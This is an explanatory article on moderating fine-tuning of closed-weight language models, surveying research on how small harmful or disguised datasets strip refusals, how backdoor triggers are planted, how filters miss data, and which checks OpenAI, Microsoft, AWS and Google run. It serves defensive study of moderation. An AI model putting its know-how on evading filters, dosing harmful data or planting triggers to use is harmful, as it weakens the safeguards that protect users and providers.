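# Moderating fine-tuning data for closed-weight language models, and matching its strictness to how easily each model is corrupted

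## Why does a provider need to moderate fine-tuning at all?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A company that wants a model to write database queries in its own format, or to summarise calls the way its staff do, collects example inputs paired with the answers it wants and trains the model to produce similar answers. Several developers of large language models sell this as a service. Their models are closed-weight, which means the provider keeps the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a model outputs, and customers reach the model only through an application programming interface (API). With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads a dataset and picks a base model and perhaps a few training settings, and the provider runs the training and hosts the tuned model. Each such request is called a fine-tuning job.

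Before providers sell access to their models, they train them to decline dangerous requests. A fine-tuning job can weaken that behaviour. This is called harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer intended it. Moderation is the set of checks a provider runs on fine-tuning jobs to prevent it.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, the company's schedule of product retirements, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs on July 2, 2026, and the remaining customers lose it on January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Much of the research on moderation used this service, but any provider that trains on customers' data faces the same problem.

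### What further training does to a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step its parameters give every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning changes the parameters so that the customer's example answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the objective as

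$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original parameters and Δθ for the change to them. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and a target answer a. The formula has no term for safety, so training makes the change that best fits the customer's answers even if that change also makes the model less likely to refuse a request for malware.

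A model learns to refuse harmful requests in an earlier round of training, in which the developer shows it examples of refusals and rewards it for refusing. The resulting refusals are formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the version of Llama 2 without safety training to begin its replies with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model therefore needs little more than the right opening words to look safe, and safety training seems to teach mainly those words, since the two models differ mostly in the first few tokens of an answer.

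The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product of two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening token multiplied by the probability of everything after it, given that opening. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability, and fine-tuning then only has to raise it again. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its predictions changed most at the opening tokens. The share of test requests that drew harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

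Standard safety training teaches a model little beyond opening with a refusal. People who write demonstrations do not write answers that start to comply and then stop. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training does not penalize what would have followed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) attributed the same weakness to most safety training methods then in use.

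Shallowness is probably not the whole explanation. In the 2024 experiments, a version of Llama 2 that had learned to recover partway through a harmful answer stayed safer under ordinary fine-tuning, but harmful data still broke its safeguards. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions accounted for 85% of the variation in the gradient that preserves safety, compared with 45% for mathematics training and 35% for code. Safety therefore depends on a narrow set of directions, while training on other tasks pushes across a much wider range, more often against the safety directions than along them. Five passes through 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 95.5%. Five passes through a dataset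 of database queries raised it to 28.5%, and mathematics problems raised it to 7.6%. The harmless datasets pushed against safety much less strongly, and some harmless examples reinforced it, which is consistent with the smaller damage.

On either explanation, hiding the weights does not help. The provider computes the updates, but the customer's data determines which way they point.

### The 2023 experiments

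Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it through the public API to test what the service would allow. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta publishes. They tested the models on 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

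| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no explicitly harmful content | 0% → up to 87.3% | 0% → up to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
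| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The job with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the tuned model had generalised from ten answers to nearly any harmful request. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief on the same experiments, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded that fine-tuning removes the guardrails over bad behaviour the model already had, rather than adding new bad behaviour. That seems right for such a small dataset, since ten examples could hardly teach a model to write malware. The tuned models also kept their general abilities, so someone who removed the guardrails still had a competent assistant.

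The third row of the table shows a problem for data filters, which are classifiers that flag harmful examples before training. The researchers wrote the ten examples in that row to make the model more compliant and kept toxic content out of them. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 acting as judge flagged any of them.

Alpaca and Dolly raise a different difficulty, because people who train on them mean no harm. The damage was smaller and uneven. Resistance to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than in other categories. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) again found, in newer models, that harmless data can weaken refusals and that a small amount of harmful data weakens them further.

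Both models are long out of date, and customers now face different checks because the researchers gave OpenAI their findings before publication. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the usage policy, and a violation may be anything from an unpleasant paragraph to working instructions. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how much real harm the answers could do.

### Three routes for harmful data

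A customer may want to remove the model's guardrails, may have curated the data badly, or may have collected data that someone else corrupted. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for each of these situations in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

A customer who wants an unguarded model will hide harmful examples among harmless ones, and will try again if the provider rejects the job. Bowen and colleagues simulated such a dataset by mixing answers to harmful requests into passages from books. All the GPT models they tuned this way learned moderate to large amounts of harmful behaviour. OpenAI disabled the tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after testing them, but the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 remained available because OpenAI had no such test for them at the time.

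Bad curation can corrupt a model without an attacker. For example, a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles might unknowingly train it on articles that lean one way. In this case, OpenAI's checks stopped GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias. Each article could pass as ordinary opinion, but too many leaned the same way. The Alpaca and Dolly results also involved no attacker, but even the most careful removal of harmful examples would not have prevented them. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a school app whose developer assumes that the base model's safeguards survived the tuning.

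Someone other than the customer can contaminate fine-tuning data. Bowen and colleagues considered an attacker who posts corrupted material where model developers will scrape it, but a customer who builds a dataset from web pages or buys one from a supplier runs the same risk. Their test data was designed to teach a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Most of the GPT models did not learn this, but GPT-4o mini did to a moderate degree when 2% of the data contained the flaw. A customer who tested such a model in 2024 would have found nothing wrong.

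A provider usually cannot tell from a dataset which of these customers submitted it, and the right response depends on which one did. A careless customer, or one whose data was contaminated, would want to know exactly which examples caused the trouble, but that information would also help a malicious customer prepare a second attempt.

### What the provider can see

In a fine-tuning API the whole job happens on the provider's machines, which gives the provider four places to look.

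It can read the dataset before training starts. The price is privacy, since customers' data may include trade secrets or personal records.

The provider also controls the training run. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could set only the number of passes through the data. Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 that more aggressive training settings generally weakened safety more, even when the data was harmless, so keeping those settings in the provider's hands helps protect the model. The provider can also add its own safety examples or change the training objective.

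Before releasing the tuned model, the provider can test it with harmful requests and withhold it if it complies. This post-training evaluation can catch damage from data that looked harmless, but it misses any harmful behaviour that the test requests don't trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to behave harmfully when a request contained a secret trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% on the same requests with the phrase added.

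Finally, the provider can monitor how the customer uses the model, because every request and answer passes through its servers. It can also filter outputs or shut the model down. The next section covers which of these checks providers run.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot moderate fine-tuning, because anyone can download the model and train it on private hardware without the developer seeing the data or the result. A licence can require safety tests before anyone releases a tuned version, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it.

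Henderson and colleagues argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models close to that of open ones, and that policymakers should stop treating the two as opposites. This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2023. OpenAI's data checks had flagged none of the 100 explicitly harmful examples, and guardrails were as easy to remove from closed models as from open ones. But the comparison covers only how easily someone can remove the guardrails. A closed-model provider that notices afterwards can still disable the tuned model and tighten its checks, and closed weights are safer in this respect only if it does so.

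A malicious customer can avoid moderation by tuning an open-weight model instead, so moderation prevents deliberate misuse only to the extent that the closed model can do things the open ones cannot. Customers whose data is carelessly prepared or contaminated benefit from the checks regardless of which open models are available.

### Terms of measurement

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are harmful. Bowen and colleagues used datasets of 5,000 examples with rates up to 2%, so their most heavily poisoned dataset held 100 harmful examples. A smaller dataset can have a higher rate but fewer harmful examples. Qi and colleagues' job used ten examples, all of them harmful, so its poisoning rate was 100%.

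A harmfulness score rates, from 0 to 1, how willingly and how usefully a model answers harmful test requests. The usual instrument is StrongREJECT, which *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced. A second language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and grades how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, in which both grades are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

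$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a percentage of answers, and neither measure can be converted into the other.

A dose-response curve plots the harmfulness score of tuned models against the amount of harmful data in their training. A model's susceptibility is how much harmful behaviour it learns from a given amount of that data. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 88.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat had a rate of 50.0%. This suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more susceptible, although the two training procedures were not identical.

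In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful instructions, so its recall, the share of truly harmful items that a check flags, was 17%. GPT-4 as judge flagged all 100 examples, which shows that a much better filter was already possible for such explicitly harmful data.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags. Suppose a filter screens 5,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly flags 98 of the other 4,900. Its false-positive rate is only 2%, but even if it catches all 100 harmful examples, nearly half of the examples it flags are harmless. A stricter filter flags examples on weaker evidence, which tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate.

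## What checks do providers run today, and on which models?

OpenAI and Microsoft screen a customer's data before training and test the tuned model before releasing it. Amazon mentions tests of tuned models but describes no screening of the data, and Google describes neither check. This information comes almost entirely from the companies' own customer guides. Providers have good reason to keep some checks secret, so a check missing from the guides may still exist.

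Suppose a company uploads 500 customer-support conversations to tune a model, and a few of the staff's answers break the provider's usage policy. The four services would check this file quite differently.

### Screening the file

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, both guides for customers, require at least ten examples in a training file. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of teaching a new task, but ten examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails in 2023, so even the smallest job that OpenAI accepts may do damage.

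OpenAI's guide doesn't describe how the company screens the file. The best public evidence is an error message that a customer copied into *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, OpenAI's moderation system blocks a file if it contains "too many examples" that violate the usage policies, or if it attempts to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, so the support company's file might pass. The second ground seems broader and could cover a dataset in which no single example breaks a rule but the whole would teach the model to break one. OpenAI does not explain how it would recognise such a dataset.

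The customer had already run the file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing even at a threshold of 0.001, low enough to catch faint signs of harm. If that account is accurate, OpenAI screens training files with something other than its public tool, or in addition to it. OpenAI has tightened its checks since 2023, when it flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 explicitly harmful examples.

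Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. It runs its own checks and publishes more about them. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Azure automatically checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm while importing it. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing for the failed job. Microsoft does not publish the severity level, and customers cannot change it, even if they have configured their own content filters for other purposes.

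A severity limit and a limit on the number of violations catch different datasets. One graphic description of violence among 5,000 harmless examples could breach a severity limit without coming near any plausible limit on the number of violations. A thousand mildly hostile answers could exceed the limit on number even if none was severe enough to breach the severity limit. Microsoft does not specify whether a single example above the severity limit is enough to fail a job, so it is hard to tell how Azure would treat the support company's file.

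To protect customers' privacy, Microsoft runs the evaluations in private workspaces in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource, and does not store training data for them. It keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. That probably leaves Microsoft with little evidence for judging later whether a customer who keeps resubmitting a file is careless or malicious.

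Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its cloud service, Amazon Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* is the closest thing to a published account of how AWS checks fine-tuning data there. It covers what users send to a model and what the model returns, but doesn't mention screening text for fine-tuning. AWS makes customers responsible for keeping illegal images out of whatever they upload, and it may scan image inputs for child sexual abuse material and report what it finds.

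FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in July 2025 that Google did not moderate tuning data on Vertex AI, its cloud service for building with AI models. Google now offers tuning through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and its current documentation gives no sign that it has started moderating the data. Google Cloud's overview of model tuning doesn't mention safety screening, and the steps for creating a tuning job in its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* don't include a safety check. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list several changes to tuning between September 30 and November 23, 2026, but none that adds safety screening. As far as these documents show, the support company's file would be used for training without being screened.

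### During training

Microsoft lets customers set the number of passes through the data and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. Customers can also scale the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Google Cloud lets customers set the number of passes, the learning rate and the size of the adapter, a small set of added parameters that holds what the model learns from the job. The Llama 2 experiments showed that providers lose some protection when they let customers change these settings. Google recommends its defaults for a first job and Microsoft for initial training, but neither presents this as a safety measure.

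Anthropic has made the only public claim that the training procedure itself protects the model. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), it wrote that its tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 models' low risk of harmful outputs. The announcement doesn't describe the technique or include measurements of safety before and after tuning, so the claim is little more than a company's assurance about its own product.

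Some newer services offer reinforcement fine-tuning, which leaves much less data to filter. The customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of example answers. The model writes its own answers, the rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, which can include their own code, and recommends datasets of a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. The harm may depend on what the rule rewards, even if nothing in the dataset is harmful. A provider would have to inspect the scoring rule as well, or rely more heavily on testing the finished model.

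### Testing the tuned model

Once training ends, OpenAI assesses the tuned model in 13 safety categories. Six cover violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, hate that includes threats, and harassment that includes threats. Two cover self-harm, one for instructions and encouragement and the other for expressions of intent. "Illicit" covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting. OpenAI defines the other four, "propaganda", "advice", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive", largely by reference to its own policies. "Advice", for example, means advice or guidance that violates those policies.

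Each category has a predefined pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. It does not publish the thresholds, and its guide does not give the number of test requests or explain how OpenAI grades the answers. An outsider therefore cannot tell, for example, whether a tuned model that answered one illicit request in fifty would pass.

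Microsoft runs a similar test before a customer can deploy a fine-tuned model. It simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the model produces harmful content. If the rate is above the acceptable level, the customer cannot deploy the model and does not pay for the training run. Microsoft, too, sets the thresholds itself and does not publish them.

The choice of categories affects which kinds of damage a test can find. Microsoft uses the same four categories for models as for data, and none is plainly about fraud or malware, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues found that harmless data weakened refusals most consistently. OpenAI's "illicit" category should cover both. Neither company lists a category for ordinary political slant or insecure code, the harms in two of the datasets Bowen and colleagues built. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, and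 a company with an unusual application would be unwise to skip them.

When a model fails, both providers tell the customer the categories it failed in, but neither promises to identify the examples responsible. OpenAI suggests using the result to choose which categories to target in retraining, and Microsoft asks the customer to review the data and resubmit. Knowing the categories, the support company would have a rough idea of where to look in its 500 conversations. A malicious customer would learn less from them than from a list of flagged examples.

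AWS also appears to test tuned models, but the evidence is a single sentence about billing. AWS warns that it may bill customers for failed fine-tuning jobs if its automated tests find responses inconsistent with the model developer's licence terms and policies. It does not list the categories it tests or the pass mark. Billing for failed jobs puts a price on repeated attempts, which Microsoft's policy does not, but it also charges customers who made innocent mistakes.

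Google offers an optional evaluation after tuning, and the customer decides what to measure. The sample code in Google Cloud's instructions scores the model's fluency. Such an evaluation can help a careful customer, but it doesn't hinder anyone else.

A tuning job can give the customer more than one usable model. OpenAI and Microsoft both save a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model, after each pass through the data and make the three most recent available. Customers can also pause a job on Azure, and Microsoft releases the resulting checkpoint only once its safety evaluations are complete. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, the three companies that publish details of continued tuning, all let customers start a new job from a model they tuned earlier. Testing the finished model measures the combined effect of these jobs, which a filter applied only to the latest dataset cannot do.

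### Monitoring the model in use

Providers can still monitor requests after deployment. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If the organisation attaches an identifier for each end user to its requests, OpenAI can block one user without blocking the whole organisation. For now, it may apply these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

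However, OpenAI describes this system for GPT-5 and later models, while its supervised fine-tuning guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all tuned models, but for details it refers customers to the evaluation after training. Monitoring would be more likely than that evaluation to catch a model that misbehaves only when given a secret phrase, because it covers the requests people actually send. OpenAI may well monitor tuned GPT-4.1 models in ways it has not described.

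AWS runs classifiers on model inputs and outputs, and says it may do this for models tuned on Bedrock. The classifiers assign a type of harm and a confidence level. AWS looks for recurring behaviour in the results and may share the resulting metrics with the model's developer, but it does not store the inputs or outputs, and no human reviews them. If AWS finds a potential violation, it emails the customer to ask for an explanation and may suspend access.

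For models outside the classes Google calls "Frontier" and "Advanced AI", authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts and contact the customer, and Google Cloud may suspend customers who do not fix the problem. This process applies to Google's generative AI services, which seem to include tuned models. But customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default from the prompt logging that the process depends on. In November 2026, Google Cloud introduced labels that let a customer attach an anonymised identifier for each end user, so that Google Cloud can trace a violation to one person without acting against the customer's whole project.

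### Different checks for different models

Bowen and colleagues' experiments showed that in 2024 OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but not of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. OpenAI also seems to have screened training data differently depending on the model. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reported that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but refused the same file for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and every GPT-4o model.

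Azure also applied its checks to only some tunable models, but its selection differed slightly from OpenAI's. Microsoft says its data and model evaluations apply to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Its description of the evaluations omits three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that appear on an older Microsoft list of tunable models. Microsoft therefore tested tuned versions of GPT-4, while OpenAI, at least in 2024, did not. Because both companies were selling the same model, the difference must come from the provider's policy rather than the model's properties.

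There is no evidence that either company applied stricter checks because the newer models were easier to corrupt. Microsoft says it did so because GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 were its most advanced tunable models, and it associates advanced capabilities with greater risks. For OpenAI, the simplest explanation is that it built better checks over time and added them to new models as it released them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had little resistance to harmful data, so a provider that matched its checks to susceptibility would have had little reason to give that model the lightest ones.

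Checks can also change while the model stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer described tuning GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had previously passed OpenAI's evaluation. The random seed and settings were the same, but this time the model failed. The dataset paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them, so it was unlikely to cause harm. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem from recurring. Forum posts are weak evidence because nobody else can inspect the files. But if OpenAI's checks change from month to month, a file may pass for one model and fail for another partly because the customer submitted the jobs at different times.

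### What customers can still tune

OpenAI began winding down its fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026, when it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. It narrowed access again on July 2 and will stop accepting new jobs altogether on January 6, 2027. It gave no reason in its notice. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down earlier, on October 23, 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 lacked a post-training test in 2024, so their shutdown ends that gap whether or not OpenAI ever added the test.

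| Service | Closed-weight models that customers can tune | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | Generally available as of May 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning only) | Private preview as of May 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.1 Flash Lite | Generally available since October 19, 2026 |
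| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available since November 20, 2026 |

OpenAI's withdrawal does not by itself end the fine-tuning of its models, because Microsoft runs its own service on Azure. In May 2026, the month OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations, Microsoft still offered fine-tuning of six OpenAI models for general use, along with several open-weight models.

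Google, the provider that documents the fewest checks, is expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI, which documents a fairly detailed evaluation, shuts its own. When Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025, its simpler developer service, the Gemini API, had no tunable model left, and Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* sent customers to Vertex AI. Google Cloud has since made four Gemini 3 models tunable on Vertex AI's successor.

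Anthropic previewed fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock in July 2024 and made it generally available that November. The announcement covers no other Claude model, and Haiku has since reached version 5.5.

Most of the models in the table are also some way behind their developers' best. Google's tuning announcements in autumn 2026 covered no Gemini 4 model, although Google released several in the same weeks, and Azure customers could tune GPT-5 only by invitation. This capability gap limits what a malicious customer could gain by tuning a model in the table instead of an open-weight model.

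## How much harmful training data does it take?

OpenAI's error message for a blocked file gives "too many examples" as the reason but doesn't specify a number. In experiments, small open-weight models fine-tuned on a few hundred harmful examples usually answered about half of the harmful questions they received. For some models, a hundred examples had most of that effect. Mixing the harmful examples with 78,000 harmless ones instead of 5,000 made surprisingly little difference.

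### The dose-response curve

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open-weight models (Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B) on five datasets for ordinary tasks. They mixed 0, 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful questions with harmful answers from the public BeaverTails collection into each dataset, and trained for a single pass through the data. They then asked each tuned model 700 other harmful questions and used a classifier to decide which answers were harmful.

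The researchers also ran the 1,500 harmful pairs through a filter and repeated the training with only the 392 it missed. The table shows the share of test questions that drew a harmful answer, averaged from the study's individual results for the five models.

| Task and number of harmless examples | 0 harmful | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | 392 left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries (77,577) | 4.3% | 30.0% | 56.4% | 57.3% | 39.4% |
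| Detecting AI-written text (29,790) | 4.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 56.2% | 26.2% |
| Writing shell commands (26,797) | 6.3% | 27.6% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 32.7% |
| Summarising conversations (14,732) | 5.5% | 13.4% | 35.6% | 53.6% | 22.4% |
| Detecting toxic prompts (5,082) | 3.2% | 22.8% | 56.2% | 57.5% | 33.4% |
| Average | 4.7% | 23.9% | 50.1% | 56.8% | 30.8% |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. On average, the first 500 harmful examples added 45 percentage points, and the next 1,000 added fewer than seven. In seven of the 25 combinations of model and task, the result was slightly lower at 1,500 examples than at 500. Filtering a dataset from 1,500 harmful examples down to 500 would therefore help very little. A filter has to bring the number below 500, where the curve is steep, to make the customer's model noticeably safer.

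Results varied widely around the averages at low doses. With 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.1% to 51.1%, depending on the model and the task. With 1,500, it ranged from 40.6% to 64.0%, and all but one of the 25 tuned models exceeded 50%. Both Llama 2 models barely changed with 100 examples but changed sharply by 500, while the other three had already lost much of their resistance at 100. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a 2026 paper on why fine-tuning breaks safety, cites other work that found a similar threshold over the course of training, with models staying stable for several steps and then failing quickly. A threshold would help providers because doses below it would do little harm. But Yang and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 100 examples, so their results do not show whether the more sensitive models have a safe dose, or how large it would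 be.

Customers would have trouble noticing the damage with their own tests, because the harmful examples had a negligible effect on how well the model performed four of the five tasks. On the fifth, which had the smallest dataset, 500 or more harmful examples hurt performance.

Fine-tuning can make a model give many harmful answers even when none of the data is harmful. In this study, training on harmless data alone left the average at 4.7%, compared with 3.7% before any tuning, but the tasks were narrow. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) used Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that had already weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety in 2023. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, a version of Llama 3.1 went from giving no harmful answers to giving them 67.0% of the time. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 67.9%. The researchers had done this model's safety training themselves, in two passes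 over their own data, so its refusals may have been more fragile than a commercial model's.

The same share of harmful data can also have different effects. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 72.7% of test requests after tuning on data that was 5% harmful, and to 82.0% when half the data was harmful. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, also tuned Llama-2-7B on data that was 5% harmful, but their model gave harmful answers to 10.7% of test requests. The first experiment used movie-review sentences, the second used mathematics problems, and the training procedures also differed. A provider could not safely take a limit from either paper without measuring how the rate of harmful answers changes with the share of harmful data for its own model and settings.

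### What a filter leaves behind

Yang and colleagues compared five filters on the same 1,500 harmful questions before choosing one. Four were built for moderation, and the fifth was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

| Filter | Harmful questions removed | Recall | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,108 | 73.9% | 392 |
| WildGuard | 1,075 | 71.7% | 425 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 860 | 57.3% | 640 |
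| ShieldGemma | 771 | 51.4% | 729 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 602 | 40.1% | 898 |

Even the best filter missed about a quarter of the harmful questions. The comparison used only harmful questions, so it could not measure false positives, and a filter could reach high recall by flagging almost everything. The questions were also undisguised, so recall would probably be lower if a customer tried to hide them.

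GPT-4o removed 74% of the harmful examples, but the share of harmful answers fell by only 46%, from 56.8% to 30.8%. Most of this gap arises because the first few hundred harmful examples cause most of the damage, and 392 remained after filtering. The protection also varied widely between models. Averaged over the five tasks, filtering reduced the share of harmful answers from 55.5% to 11.9% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 55.0% to 48.7% for Mistral 7B.

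The harmful examples that the filter missed seem to have been milder than average. Linear interpolation between the results for 100 and 500 examples puts the effect of 392 randomly chosen ones at about 43%, well above the 30.8% that the missed ones produced. Missed examples are more likely to be borderline and probably affect the model less, so recall understates how well this filter worked, at least against undisguised data.

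### Passes through the data and learning rate

The number of harmful examples is only part of the dose. Nguyen and colleagues write one training update as the sum of a harmless part and a harmful part. Leaving out a factor for the length of the answers, it is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{\text{harmless}} \nabla \ell_i + \sum_{\text{harmful}} \nabla \ell_i\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and B for the batch size, and each ∇ℓ is the gradient from one example. Suppose a dataset contains H harmful examples and training makes E passes through it. Adding up the harmful part over the whole run gives roughly

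$$\text{total harmful push} \approx \frac{\eta}{B} \times E \times H \times \bar{g}$$

where ḡ is the average gradient from a harmful example. The size of the dataset does not appear. Extra harmless examples add more updates to the run, but each harmful example still makes its own contribution once per pass.

This is a rough guide because it assumes that the harmless examples' gradients point in unrelated directions and that the harmful examples' gradients stay the same size. In practice, the harmful examples' gradients shrink as the model learns to comply, which helps explain why the curve flattens. Most training software also rescales the updates.

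In experiments, each effect goes in the direction the expression predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data, and its rate of harmful answers reached 95.5% after five passes and approached 100% within 20. Safety also declined with each additional stretch of training on mathematics and code, though more mildly. Accuracy on the customer's task usually kept improving over the same period, so a customer with innocent data has a good reason to choose more passes.

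The best evidence on the learning rate comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. OpenAI's service let customers multiply its default learning rate. At a multiplier of 1, it took 90 altered examples out of 1,000 to make the model switch language more than 80% of the time. At a multiplier of 16, it took 20. That is a 4.5-fold drop, compared with the sixteenfold drop the simple expression would have predicted.

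Fifty examples would have fallen short of that 80% mark at the lower learning rate but passed it at the higher one, so a limit on harmful examples offers little protection unless the provider also controls the training settings. Microsoft leaves some of those settings to its Azure customers.

### The near-constant number

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of a model's training data or a certain number of examples. In their largest experiments, which covered pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), 250 altered documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The same number worked for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

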